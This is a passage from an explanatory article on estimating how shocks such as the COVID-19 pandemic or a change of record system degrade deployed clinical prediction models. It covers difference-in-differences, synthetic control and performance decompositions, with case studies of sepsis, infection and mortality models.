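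Estimating the effect separately for each month can show a trend that an average doesn't show. The 18 percent error at the affected hospitals could be the average of 21, 18 and 15 percent in the first three months after onset. If error at the unaffected hospitals was 12 percent throughout, the effects are 9, 6 and 3 percentage points. A frozen model doesn't learn, so the improvement must have come from changes in the patients, the hospitals or the records.

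An event study needs parallel trends between groups of sites with different onset dates, and no reactions before onset. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) relaxes the second condition by allowing reactions to begin up to a known number of periods early. How strong the parallel-trends condition must be depends on which sites researchers use for comparison. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) explains that if trends are parallel only after the shock, researchers can use only sites that are never hit. Using sites that have not been hit yet requires parallel trends before as well as after the shock. Researchers often need those sites because an epidemic may eventually reach every hospital, after which no comparison sites remain.

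Roth also notes that when onset dates and effects both vary, estimating the equation above by ordinary regression can mix one month's effects into the coefficient for another. Newer methods avoid this by making each comparison between hit and unhit sites separately and then averaging the results.

### Synthetic control

When the shock hits only one site, or very few, no single unaffected site may resemble it closely enough. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several. If site 1 is affected and sites 2 to J + 1 are not, the estimated effect in period t is

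τ̂₁ₜ = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1

The researcher chooses the weights so that the average matches the affected site as closely as possible before the shock, both in its scores and in other characteristics that help predict them. Abadie illustrates this with a study of how reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's economy. The best match was 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. Before reunification, this weighted average had nearly the same income per person as West Germany, unlike a simple average of 16 rich countries.

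In the hospital example, suppose the virus reached only one hospital, where the model's error rate rose from 10 to 18 percent. Two unaffected hospitals had error rates of 8 and 14 percent before the outbreak, and 9 and 18 percent after. A weighted average of these two, with two thirds on the first and one third on the second, is exactly 10 percent before the outbreak, the same as the affected hospital. The same weights give 12 percent after the outbreak, compared with 18 percent at the affected hospital, so the estimated effect is again 6 points.

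The assumption is that a mixture that closely matched the affected site before the shock would have kept matching it without the shock. A match on one number, as here, is weak evidence for that. Abadie recommends using data from many periods before the shock, because with few periods and many candidate sites, some mixture will probably fit by luck. The shock also must not have affected the candidates, even indirectly, such as through patients transferred from the affected hospital. If the affected hospital had a lower error than every candidate, no weighted average of them could match it.

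Researchers can calculate and publish the weights before they see any scores from after the shock. Doing so prevents them from choosing the comparison that gives the result they want.

### When the shock hits everyone at once

An interrupted time series is the obvious choice for a shock that hits every site on the same day, since the other three designs need sites that escaped it, at least for a while. If some sites were hit harder than others, researchers can also compare them by the strength of the shock. But Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* that estimating the effect of a somewhat stronger shock requires a stronger form of parallel trends, one that also covers how sites would have fared at other strengths. Roughly, the lightly hit hospitals must be a good guide to how the badly hit ones would have done under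 a light outbreak.

Another option is to run the interrupted time series on the gap between the frozen model's error and the reference model's, instead of on the frozen model's error alone. Anything that raises both errors by the same amount then cancels out, even if it happened everywhere at once.

### Harder cases or a failure to generalize

The 6 points are an estimate of how much the outbreak raised the model's error, but they don't show that the model generalized badly. Patients with the new virus may get worse so unpredictably that even a model trained on thousands of them would often be wrong.

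Koh and colleagues discuss the same problem for a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model was trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and even a model trained there would score lower. They therefore compared the European model with one trained on a mixture of both regions, using the same North American test. The mixed model scored 63.3 percent and the European one 49.6 percent, so the difficulty of the North American fields can't explain that difference.

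For a shock, the quantity to estimate is the growth in the gap between the frozen model and the reference. Let G be the frozen model's error minus the reference's. Then

failure to generalize = (G affected, after − G affected, before) − (G unaffected, after − G unaffected, before)

In the example, this is (4 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 3 points. The reference's own difference-in-differences, (14 − 9) − (11 − 9), is also 3 points, and measures how much harder the task became. So half of the 6 points is added difficulty and half is failure to generalize. The 4-point gap after the outbreak overstates the failure to generalize, because the frozen model was already 1 point worse than the reference before the virus arrived.

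This calculation has the same form as a triple difference in economics. Baker and colleagues describe policies that some states adopt but that apply only to part of the population, such as women. Even if women's outcomes would have changed differently in the two groups of states without the policy, the estimate is valid as long as the difference between women's and men's trends would have been the same in both groups. In the hospital example, the frozen model corresponds to women and the reference to men, so trends can differ between the two groups of hospitals as long as they differ equally for both models. But the reference is also exposed to the virus, whereas men aren't subject to the policy, so the result measures only the *extra* harm to the frozen model. Baker and colleagues also warn that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another can give a badly biased estimate if sites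 have different onset dates or the researchers adjust for other variables.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters in practice. In US data on people hospitalized with COVID-19, Zhou and colleagues measured how well models ranked patients who died above patients who survived. Newly trained models did better in some months than in others, and older models' scores loosely followed the same pattern. A researcher who saw only an older model's bad months might have blamed its age, even though new models also tended to do worse in those months.

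The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 patients in each group and period, the 6 points have a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. If the researchers scored the two models on separate patients, the 3 points would have a standard error of about 2, so the true value could easily be zero. Scoring both models on the same patients should reduce that error, because the models will often be wrong about the same people. The uncertainty is larger if patients at one hospital share the same local outbreak.

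Even a precise estimate of 3 points doesn't mean the model's makers could have avoided the failure, because some of it may come from concept shift.

### When the reference is poor

The split between difficulty and failure to generalize is only as reliable as the reference. If the refitted model's error at the affected hospitals after the outbreak had been 17 percent instead of 14, the gap would have stayed at 1 point, and all 6 points would look like added difficulty. If the error had been 11 percent, all 6 would look like failure to generalize.

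A reference can be too weak because it was fitted to too little data. This is most likely just after a shock, when researchers most want an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that performance in their smallest dataset was especially variable and uncertain early in the pandemic. That dataset covered 35,293 patients from southwestern Pennsylvania over two years, of whom 1,516 died. One way to check for this problem is to refit the reference on larger and larger samples. If its error is still falling at the largest sample, the 3 points are probably an underestimate.

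Koh and colleagues would ideally have trained their references only on data from the new setting, and on as much of it as the original models had. None of their datasets had enough new data. Training on a mixture of old and new data, as they did for wheat, needs fewer new cases. But the mixed model has to fit both settings, so it may do worse on the new one than a model trained only on that setting, which again makes the failure to generalize look smaller than it is.

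A reference can also be too strong. Researchers often pool records from all years and split them at random, so the model trains partly on future data. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained this way mostly scored higher than any model a hospital could have had at the time. Such a reference may overstate how much of the error could have been avoided with data from just after the shock. A refitted model may also do better only because hospitals started recording something new.

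When there are too few new cases to fit a model, human experts can serve as the reference. Doctors could read the same records and predict which patients will need intensive care. A small, constant advantage over the model cancels out in the calculation, but an advantage that grows after the shock does not. Doctors who have read about the virus in the news have information the frozen model lacks, and exhausted doctors may make mistakes that make the new cases look harder than they are. Giving the doctors only the information the model had helps, as does having several doctors judge each record.

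### Checks on the result

The usual way to check parallel trends is to estimate the effect of the shock before it happened. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that the event-study coefficients for earlier periods should be zero if the trends were parallel. In the hospital example, the researchers should check this for both the frozen model's error and its gap with the reference, since the final estimate depends on the gap. Passing this check doesn't prove that the trends were parallel, because they could have separated in March for some other reason, and noisy data can hide a steady drift.

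The graphs can also mislead. Roth simulated 100 sites, half of which received a treatment that did nothing. The treated half was already rising steadily relative to the rest, so a good graph should show a straight line. The traditional method did, but a popular R package showed a bend at the treatment date, and a Stata package showed a sudden drop. Each package used a different baseline before treatment than after it. The R package compared each earlier period with the one just before it, which made the steady rise look flat. It compared later periods with the last untreated one, so the rise accumulated. Researchers can fix this in the R package by choosing one baseline for all periods. Otherwise they might mistake an existing trend for the effect of a shock.

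Another check is to repeat the analysis with a placebo date, as if the shock had happened earlier. When Abadie moved the date of German reunification from 1990 back to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still closely matched the real one through the 1980s, and the two diverged only around 1990. In the hospital example, the researchers could test each of the 24 months before the outbreak as a false arrival date for the virus, using only data from before the real one. If 5 of those false dates gave an effect of 6 points or more, the real estimate would be much less convincing.

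With a synthetic control, researchers can also pretend that the shock hit each unaffected site in turn. For each site j, they divide the typical size of the mismatch after the shock by its typical size before, giving a ratio rⱼ. The p-value is the share of all sites whose ratio is at least as large as that of the affected site:

p = (number of sites with rⱼ ≥ r₁) / (J + 1)

With 16 unaffected sites, the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 0.06, however large the shock. Abadie also suggests removing one site at a time from the synthetic control. For West Germany, the estimated effect stayed negative whichever country was removed.

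Finally, the researchers can look at outcomes the shock should not affect. If the virus rarely harms newborns, the model's error on newborns should change by about the same amount in both groups of hospitals. If it rises 6 points more at the affected hospitals, the cause is probably another change there, such as in how staff record data. The researchers should pick these outcomes in advance, and they need to know the hospitals well to pick good ones. Broken bones would be a poor choice if people stopped driving and playing football when the virus arrived.

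## Finding out why the score changed

Researchers can have a good estimate of how much a shock raised a model's error and still not know why. The hospital model from the last section might be receiving more of the kinds of patients on whom it was always less accurate, or patients unlike any in its training data. Patients similar to those in the training data might now have different outcomes. Or staff might have started recording the same kinds of patients differently, in which case the best remedy may be to repair a database and leave the model unchanged.

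### Three parts of a rise in error

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a change in average error into three parts, which come from harder but familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and unfamiliar cases. Let p be the mix of inputs before the shock and q the mix after it. Let R₀(x) and R₁(x) be the frozen model's average error on cases with inputs x before and after the shock, respectively.

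To find out whether the relation changed, researchers have to compare R₀ and R₁ on the same inputs. They can only do so for inputs that occur in both periods, so Cai and colleagues define a shared mix s:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This gives the most weight to cases that are common in both periods, and none to cases that occur in only one. If E_p[R₀] is the average of R₀ over the mix p, and so on, the three parts are

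harder familiar cases = E_s[R₀] − E_p[R₀]

changed relation = E_s[R₁] − E_s[R₀]

unfamiliar cases = E_q[R₁] − E_s[R₁]

and they add up to the whole change, E_q[R₁] − E_p[R₀].

Suppose the affected hospitals, where the model's error rose from 10 to 18 percent, treat three kinds of patient. These numbers are also invented.

| Kind of patient | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Shared mix (%) | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
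|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 40 | 67 | 7 | 7 |
| Frail | 20 | 40 | 33 | 22 | 25 |
| With the virus | 0 | 20 | 0 | unknown | 26 |

Over the shared mix, the old error rates average 12 percent and the new ones 13 percent. So 2 of the 8 points (12 − 10) come from harder familiar cases, 1 point (13 − 12) from a changed relation, and 5 points (18 − 13) from unfamiliar cases. Error also rose by 2 points at the unaffected hospitals, and the 8 points still include that rise, so researchers would want to do the same calculation there and subtract the results.

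Real records have too many inputs for a table like this, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to guess whether a record comes from before or after the shock. They then weight each record by its estimated probability of coming from the other period. This gives the most weight to records that resemble those from the other period.

The answer depends on what the records contain. Suppose the model made the same mistakes on the same patients, but the hospitals had no test for the virus and virus patients looked just like routine ones in the records. Error on apparently routine patients would rise from 7 to 13.3 percent, and the same calculation would attribute 5.4 of the 8 points to a changed relation and only 1.4 to unfamiliar cases.

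Cai and colleagues produced this effect with US census data. They trained a model without education data to predict who had a job in West Virginia, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent. They attribute 6.3 points of the fall to a changed relation, with a standard error of about 1 point, and about 2 points to the other two parts together. When they added education to the West Virginia training data, the new model reached 70 percent in Maryland. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, unfamiliar cases accounted for 17.2 points, nearly the whole fall. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent, while adding an education variable would not have fixed the problem.

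### When the two periods barely overlap

The decomposition is invalid if no kind of case occurs in both periods, because there is then no shared mix. If there is a little overlap, the calculation still gives an answer, but nearly every record gets a weight close to zero, so the answer depends on a few unusual records. Researchers should suspect one of these problems if the second model can almost always identify which period a record came from.

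Even with plenty of overlap, the part of the score change attributed to unfamiliar cases is hard to interpret. In the hospital example, it comes mostly from the virus patients, for whom the model is wrong 26 percent of the time. The model may be extrapolating badly from a relation that still holds, or these patients may get worse for reasons that never applied to earlier ones. The scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because no one had the virus before the shock. This makes the method least helpful for the cases that would reveal most about how a model generalizes.

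The method also works only for measures that average an error over individual cases. This rules out AUROC, which is very common in medicine and gives the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals, but leaves both AUROC and the overlap problem to future work. *Why Did the Model Fail?* divides the change among its causes the way cooperative game theory divides proceeds among players. Cai and colleagues note that this approach doesn't handle cases that occur in only one period.

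An average score can also hide which groups are affected. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first look for subgroups on which the model's performance has fallen unacceptably, then for the variables that explain the fall.

### Which cause is most common

If a model's score usually falls because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (concept shift), the fall is weak evidence about what the model learned. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* using WhyShift, a collection of five tabular datasets covering US incomes, public health insurance, changes of address, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly by training on data from one place and testing on data from another.

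In 169 of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2 percent of these, a changed relation between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80 percent). It accounted for 89 percent of the 10.3-point fall when an income model was moved from California to Puerto Rico, and all of the 16.1-point fall when a taxi model was moved from New York to Bogotá. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changes because variables are missing from the data. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, whereas a row of census data doesn't describe the local economy.

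The same may not hold for shocks. WhyShift's only comparison over time, which took a model of public health insurance from 2010 to 2017, is the exception. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and a changed relation accounted for only 13 percent of that drop. But seven years of mostly gradual change is not a shock either, so neither figure is a good guess for a pandemic or a new law.

The kind of shift also affects how well a model's old score predicts its new one. In the comparison over time, accuracy on the old data explained 75 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new data. In five comparisons between places, where changed relations dominated, it explained between 4 and 51 percent. Researchers therefore can't assume that the model that scored best before a shock will score best after it.

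### The Michigan infection model

So far, the records have described the cases accurately, but hospitals can change their records while their patients stay the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such differences on a University of Michigan model that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *C. difficile*, a gut infection.

The researchers trained the model on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017. The records came from a research database that received them a day to a week late, after several rounds of processing. That was too late for live predictions, so the team built a second feed with a delay of under eight hours. The model ran on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021. The researchers kept its scores from the medical staff, so the scores couldn't affect treatment. Afterward, they extracted the same patients' records from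 the research database and ran the same model on them.

| Year and source of the records | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Comparing the two years in the research database isolates *temporal shift*, meaning changes in patients and care. Comparing the two versions of 2020–21 isolates *infrastructure shift*, meaning differences in how the hospital's systems extract and process the data. For AUROC, the losses are

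temporal shift = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

infrastructure shift = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

total = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

So the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but the live feed more than canceled the gain.

Calibration, unlike ranking, worsened mainly because of temporal shift. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk become infected. The Brier score, which is affected by calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise. It worsened by 0.186 − 0.163 = 0.023 because of temporal shift and by only 0.189 − 0.186 = 0.003 because of infrastructure. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to infrastructure, but this is true only of the ranking.

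Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, but it seems worse than that. Fewer than 1 percent of patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.6 percent would have had a Brier score of about 0.006. The actual scores were higher, which implies that the risk estimates were far too high in both years, perhaps partly because the researchers used each patient's highest daily estimate. The estimates rose further in 2020–21, somewhat like the rise in sepsis alerts at US hospitals in early 2020.

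The AUROC result could easily be noise. There were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total loss of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The loss from infrastructure wasn't statistically significant either. The interval for the Brier score's total change, 0.016 to 0.110, excludes zero, but its upper end is hard to reconcile with the very narrow intervals for the two scores being compared.

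The individual records provide better evidence that the feed mattered. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77 percent differed between the two versions at least once, and 20 percent differed on more than 1 percent of patient days. The live system also failed completely on 10 of 356 days. For 46 patients, the two versions led to risk estimates more than 0.5 apart, and 41 of these patients had been in the hospital during many of the failures.

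To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the database version, using data up to December 2020. Replacing patients' medication histories raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. No other replacement added more than 0.005. The histories were unreliable because the live system had to combine them from both sources, and because entries such as a drug's start and end dates can change after staff first record them.

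The 2019–20 data run to the end of June 2020 and include the pandemic's first wave, so the −0.005 for temporal shift is not an estimate of the pandemic's effect. When Ötles and colleagues compared individual months, the model generally ranked patients better during the pandemic than before it. They suspect that stricter precautions prevented infections inside the hospital, so more of the remaining cases were patients who had arrived already infected, who are easier to identify.

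### A new record system

When a hospital replaces its record system, the format of its records changes on a known date, but its patient population stays mostly the same. This happened in 2008 at the Boston hospital whose intensive care records make up MIMIC-III, a database that many medical AI researchers use. The old system, CareVue, stored heart rate under the code 211, and the new one, MetaVision, stores it under 220045. If a model takes raw codes as inputs and was trained on records from before the switch, its heart rate input will be missing for every patient afterward.

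Most researchers couldn't study this, because MIMIC-III disguises the dates to protect patients' privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They retrained four kinds of model every year on all earlier records, then tested them on the next year. With raw codes, the AUROC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell by up to 0.29 when it predicted deaths. When they used expert knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate counted as heart rate, the largest fall was 0.06. For predicting long stays, grouping reduced the largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03. It helped one of the neural networks less, reducing its largest fall in predicting deaths from 0.22 to 0.13.

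Most of the drop in the random forest's score therefore came from measurements being renamed. Whether this is a failure to generalize depends on what counts as the model. The relation between vital signs and death mostly held after the switch, and a forest with grouped codes could still use it. But a hospital that had installed the version without grouped codes would have had a very poor predictor.

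After the switch, hardly any old codes appear in the new records. With so little overlap between the two periods, Cai's decomposition would be useless with raw codes, though it could work with grouped ones. Researchers should check for changes in recording before they try to divide a fall in performance between familiar and unfamiliar patients. Most studies of MIMIC-III had split the data at random, which hides much of the problem. The random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82 with a random split, but an average of 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it on future years.

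*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses CareVue records from 2001 to 2008 and MetaVision records from 2008 to 2019 as separate groups for checking a new method of forecasting vital signs. The groups differ in period and patients as well as software, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of the new system.

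Their results within the MetaVision era are more relevant. When they trained a standard forecasting model on some years and tested it on others, its average error was 8.92. The error rose to 12.15 when they trained it on patients given low doses of drugs that raise blood pressure and tested it on patients given high doses, or the reverse. Predicting no change gave an error of 10.83. Doctors give more of these drugs to sicker patients, so a model can learn to treat a high dose as a sign that blood pressure will fall. A shock that changes how doctors treat people could therefore increase a model's error more than years of ordinary change under the same record system.

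### Reproducing the change on old data

The Michigan researchers had to wait for outcomes and then extract a year of records twice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the drop in performance before outcomes arrive. The method modifies older data with known outcomes to reproduce whatever has changed since, then tests the frozen model on the modified data.

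The main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Suppose recorded listening suddenly drops. Customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the database may have failed to match some customers to their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before. Both causes can produce the same inputs, but they call for different tests.

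Leest and colleagues compared two existing ways of estimating performance without new outcomes. One assumes that the population changed and reweights old customers to resemble the current ones. The other assumes that only the records changed. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. When customers' behavior had changed, reweighting was off by 0.01 and the other method by 0.41. When the database match had failed, reweighting was off by 0.16 and the other method by 0.05. In that case, reweighting was less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed.

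The new method reproduces both kinds of change. Suppose customers' ages are now missing from 60 percent of records, and the system fills the gaps with a standard value. The researchers delete ages from the old data at the same rate and fill the gaps the same way. They then reweight the old customers to match the current ones, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, such as country. The model's score on this altered data estimates its current performance. Repeating the test without deleting the ages gives an estimate of how much a repair would help.

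On the streaming data with missing inputs, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by 13.5 points on average. Reproducing only the fault reduced this error to 12.3 points, reproducing only the change in customers reduced it to 4.5, and reproducing both reduced it to 3.0. Reproducing both usually gave the best estimates across the datasets. One exception was the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing inputs, where assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate.

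They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring with five faults. In week 6, a failure to retrieve customer profiles affected many records, but fixing it would have helped very little, and a faulty table of payment types did more harm. In week 9, correcting the units of money would have helped most. The combined method identified this repair, but a test that ignored changes in the customers suggested it would make the model slightly worse.

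These results are promising, but the researchers created all the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers would identify them correctly. No one has yet tried the method on a live system. The method also missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8 of the simulation, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. But reweighting assumes that customers who look the same in the unaffected records still behave as they used to, so the method can't detect a shock that changes people's behavior without changing those records.

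## Pandemic evidence from models already in use

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported that there were too many. Many American hospitals used the model, which came from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts but didn't check whether they were right. Several other studies measured accuracy, either for models in use or for models that researchers trained on old data and tested on pandemic data.

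### The surge in sepsis alerts

Wong and colleagues collected the model's scores from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the weeks by each hospital's first COVID-19 case, as in an event study. The alert threshold was the same throughout, and each patient could trigger at most one alert a day.

| Start of week, in days from first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert (%) |
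|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4 |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0 |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share had stayed between 9 and 10 percent for the previous eight weeks, so an existing trend probably doesn't explain the rise. But the virus reached all 24 hospitals, so there was no comparison group, and the change varied a lot among the smaller hospitals.

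Part of the rise came from having fewer patients. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, and the people who stayed away were probably healthier than those who still came. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, raising the share to 953 / 6,634 = 14.4 percent. The drop in patients alone could not have raised it further, so at least 1,363 − 953 = 410 alerts a day need another explanation. If the missing patients had been as likely to trigger alerts as everyone else, that number would be about 741.

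The surge in alerts could mean that hospital patients were sicker than before or that the model was alerting incorrectly. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people in danger. But a model that had learned to recognize severe illness in general, instead of sepsis, would also have produced a surge. Wong and colleagues didn't collect data on which of the patients with alerts had sepsis, which would be needed to distinguish these explanations. They add that even accurate alerts may not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

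### More alerts with the same ranking

A model can produce many more alerts without getting worse at distinguishing patients who have a condition from those who don't. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury for two German hospitals, with 189,775 and 180,976 cases, and tested them on data from later years, up to 2021. At the first hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9 percent in 2018 to 17.2 percent in 2021. In both years, about 1.7 percent of patients had sepsis, and the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.956. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that longer patient records caused it. The second hospital had no such rise.

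None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC. Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium at the first hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the second, but not for kidney injury. The researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. A change in how staff assigned those codes could look like a change in the model's accuracy.

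Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but they used yearly averages, which could easily hide one. If a hospital's alert share rose from 9 to 21 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, the yearly average would be only 10.4 percent. They also scored each patient at discharge, when the record was complete, whereas hospital staff need warnings earlier. Many of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models.

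Alerts can also become less accurate because the outcome becomes rarer. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US veterans' health system uses to estimate each person's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. They applied the same formula, fitted to 2016 data, to more than 5 million veterans every December from 2016 to 2020, and counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Precision, the share of this group who were hospitalized or died, fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent.

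However, the high-risk group included about 48 percent of veterans with these outcomes at both the start and the end. The outcomes had become rarer, falling from 3.76 to 2.97 percent of veterans. Even if the score had identified exactly the same proportion of veterans with these outcomes, precision would have fallen to 14.4 percent. So nearly all of the decline was label shift, and the score's ability to rank veterans hardly changed. But its estimates for the veterans at highest risk became less well calibrated.

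Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, but the dates don't fit well. The biggest yearly drop in precision, from about 18.4 to 15.7 percent, occurred between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Their comparison of periods excludes this drop, because the pre-pandemic period ends with the December 2018 scores and the pandemic period starts with the December 2019 scores. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so they included only about two weeks of major disruption. Even if every hospitalization and death had stopped for those two weeks, the outcome rate would have fallen by about a sixth, but it fell by a fifth. Most of that fall probably had another cause.

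### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Ranking may have suffered more at a university hospital in Munich. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained two models to predict deaths after noncardiac surgery from information available before the operation. One was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and the other was a neural network. The hospital hadn't been using these models, so the researchers reconstructed how a frozen model would have performed. The pre-pandemic scores come from patients held out of training.

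| Period | Patients | Deaths | AUROC, trees | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| June–October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.899 |

The trees did worse in the first wave and then mostly recovered without retraining, while the neural network's score went up and down. The first wave had only 22 deaths, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the trees' score is wide (0.871 to 0.957) and includes their score from before the pandemic. The patients' median age also rose from 56 to 58, and the share of emergency cases rose from 18 to 23 percent. It may be harder to rank patients when more of them are seriously ill, but the study had no reference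 model to measure this and doesn't report calibration.

A follow-up study, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), reports a larger drop. It used automated model-building software to make 649 models from the same hospital's data. The 269 models with no special precautions had an average AUROC of 0.92 in January to March 2020 and 0.87 in April and May. Their average area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model can identify more of the deaths with fewer false alarms, fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

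This is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models, because the pandemic test used the same 2,251 patients and 22 deaths as the earlier study. The statistical tests compared scores across models, so they don't account for the possibility that the 22 patients who died were unusual. The starting area under the precision-recall curve, 0.22, was also high compared with the average of 0.12 on held-out patients from 2014 to 2019. Part of the later fall may therefore have occurred because outcomes were easier to predict in early 2020.

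### Missing tests

The clearest failure among the medical models was in cancer care at the University of Pennsylvania, where, since January 2019, a model has estimated each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. Doctors receive a prompt to discuss future care with anyone whose risk is at least 10 percent. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an interrupted time series to study 237,336 appointments. The model's false negative rate, the share of cases ending in death that it failed to flag, rose from 41.0 percent before the pandemic to 57.5 percent in June to December 2020, and the confidence intervals for the two rates are far apart.

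The patients were about the same age as before, had about as many other illnesses and died at a similar rate, but they had fewer laboratory tests. The share of appointments with no recent test rose from 17.7 to 24.1 percent, and the model gave those appointments an average risk of 1.5 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the rest. In effect, it often treated missing tests as a sign of good health. This may have been reasonable before the pandemic, when doctors probably had medical reasons for not ordering tests, but in 2020 many patients were avoiding the clinic.

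Missing tests probably don't explain the whole failure. The share of appointments that the model flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7 to 28.2 percent. If the model never flagged anyone without a recent test, and the patients who started missing tests were otherwise typical, the share would have fallen to 34.7 × 75.9 / 82.3 = 32.0 percent, which accounts for 2.7 of the 6.5 points. The rest could be due to shorter lists of tests, the move to video appointments, or the sickest patients being the ones who missed their tests.

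*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* provides more evidence that testing habits matter. In this study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks. They detected a shift in April 2020, but none for the pandemic as a whole. But years before the pandemic, after one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, about three times the fall in the Munich trees' score during the first wave.

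### Electricity demand under lockdown

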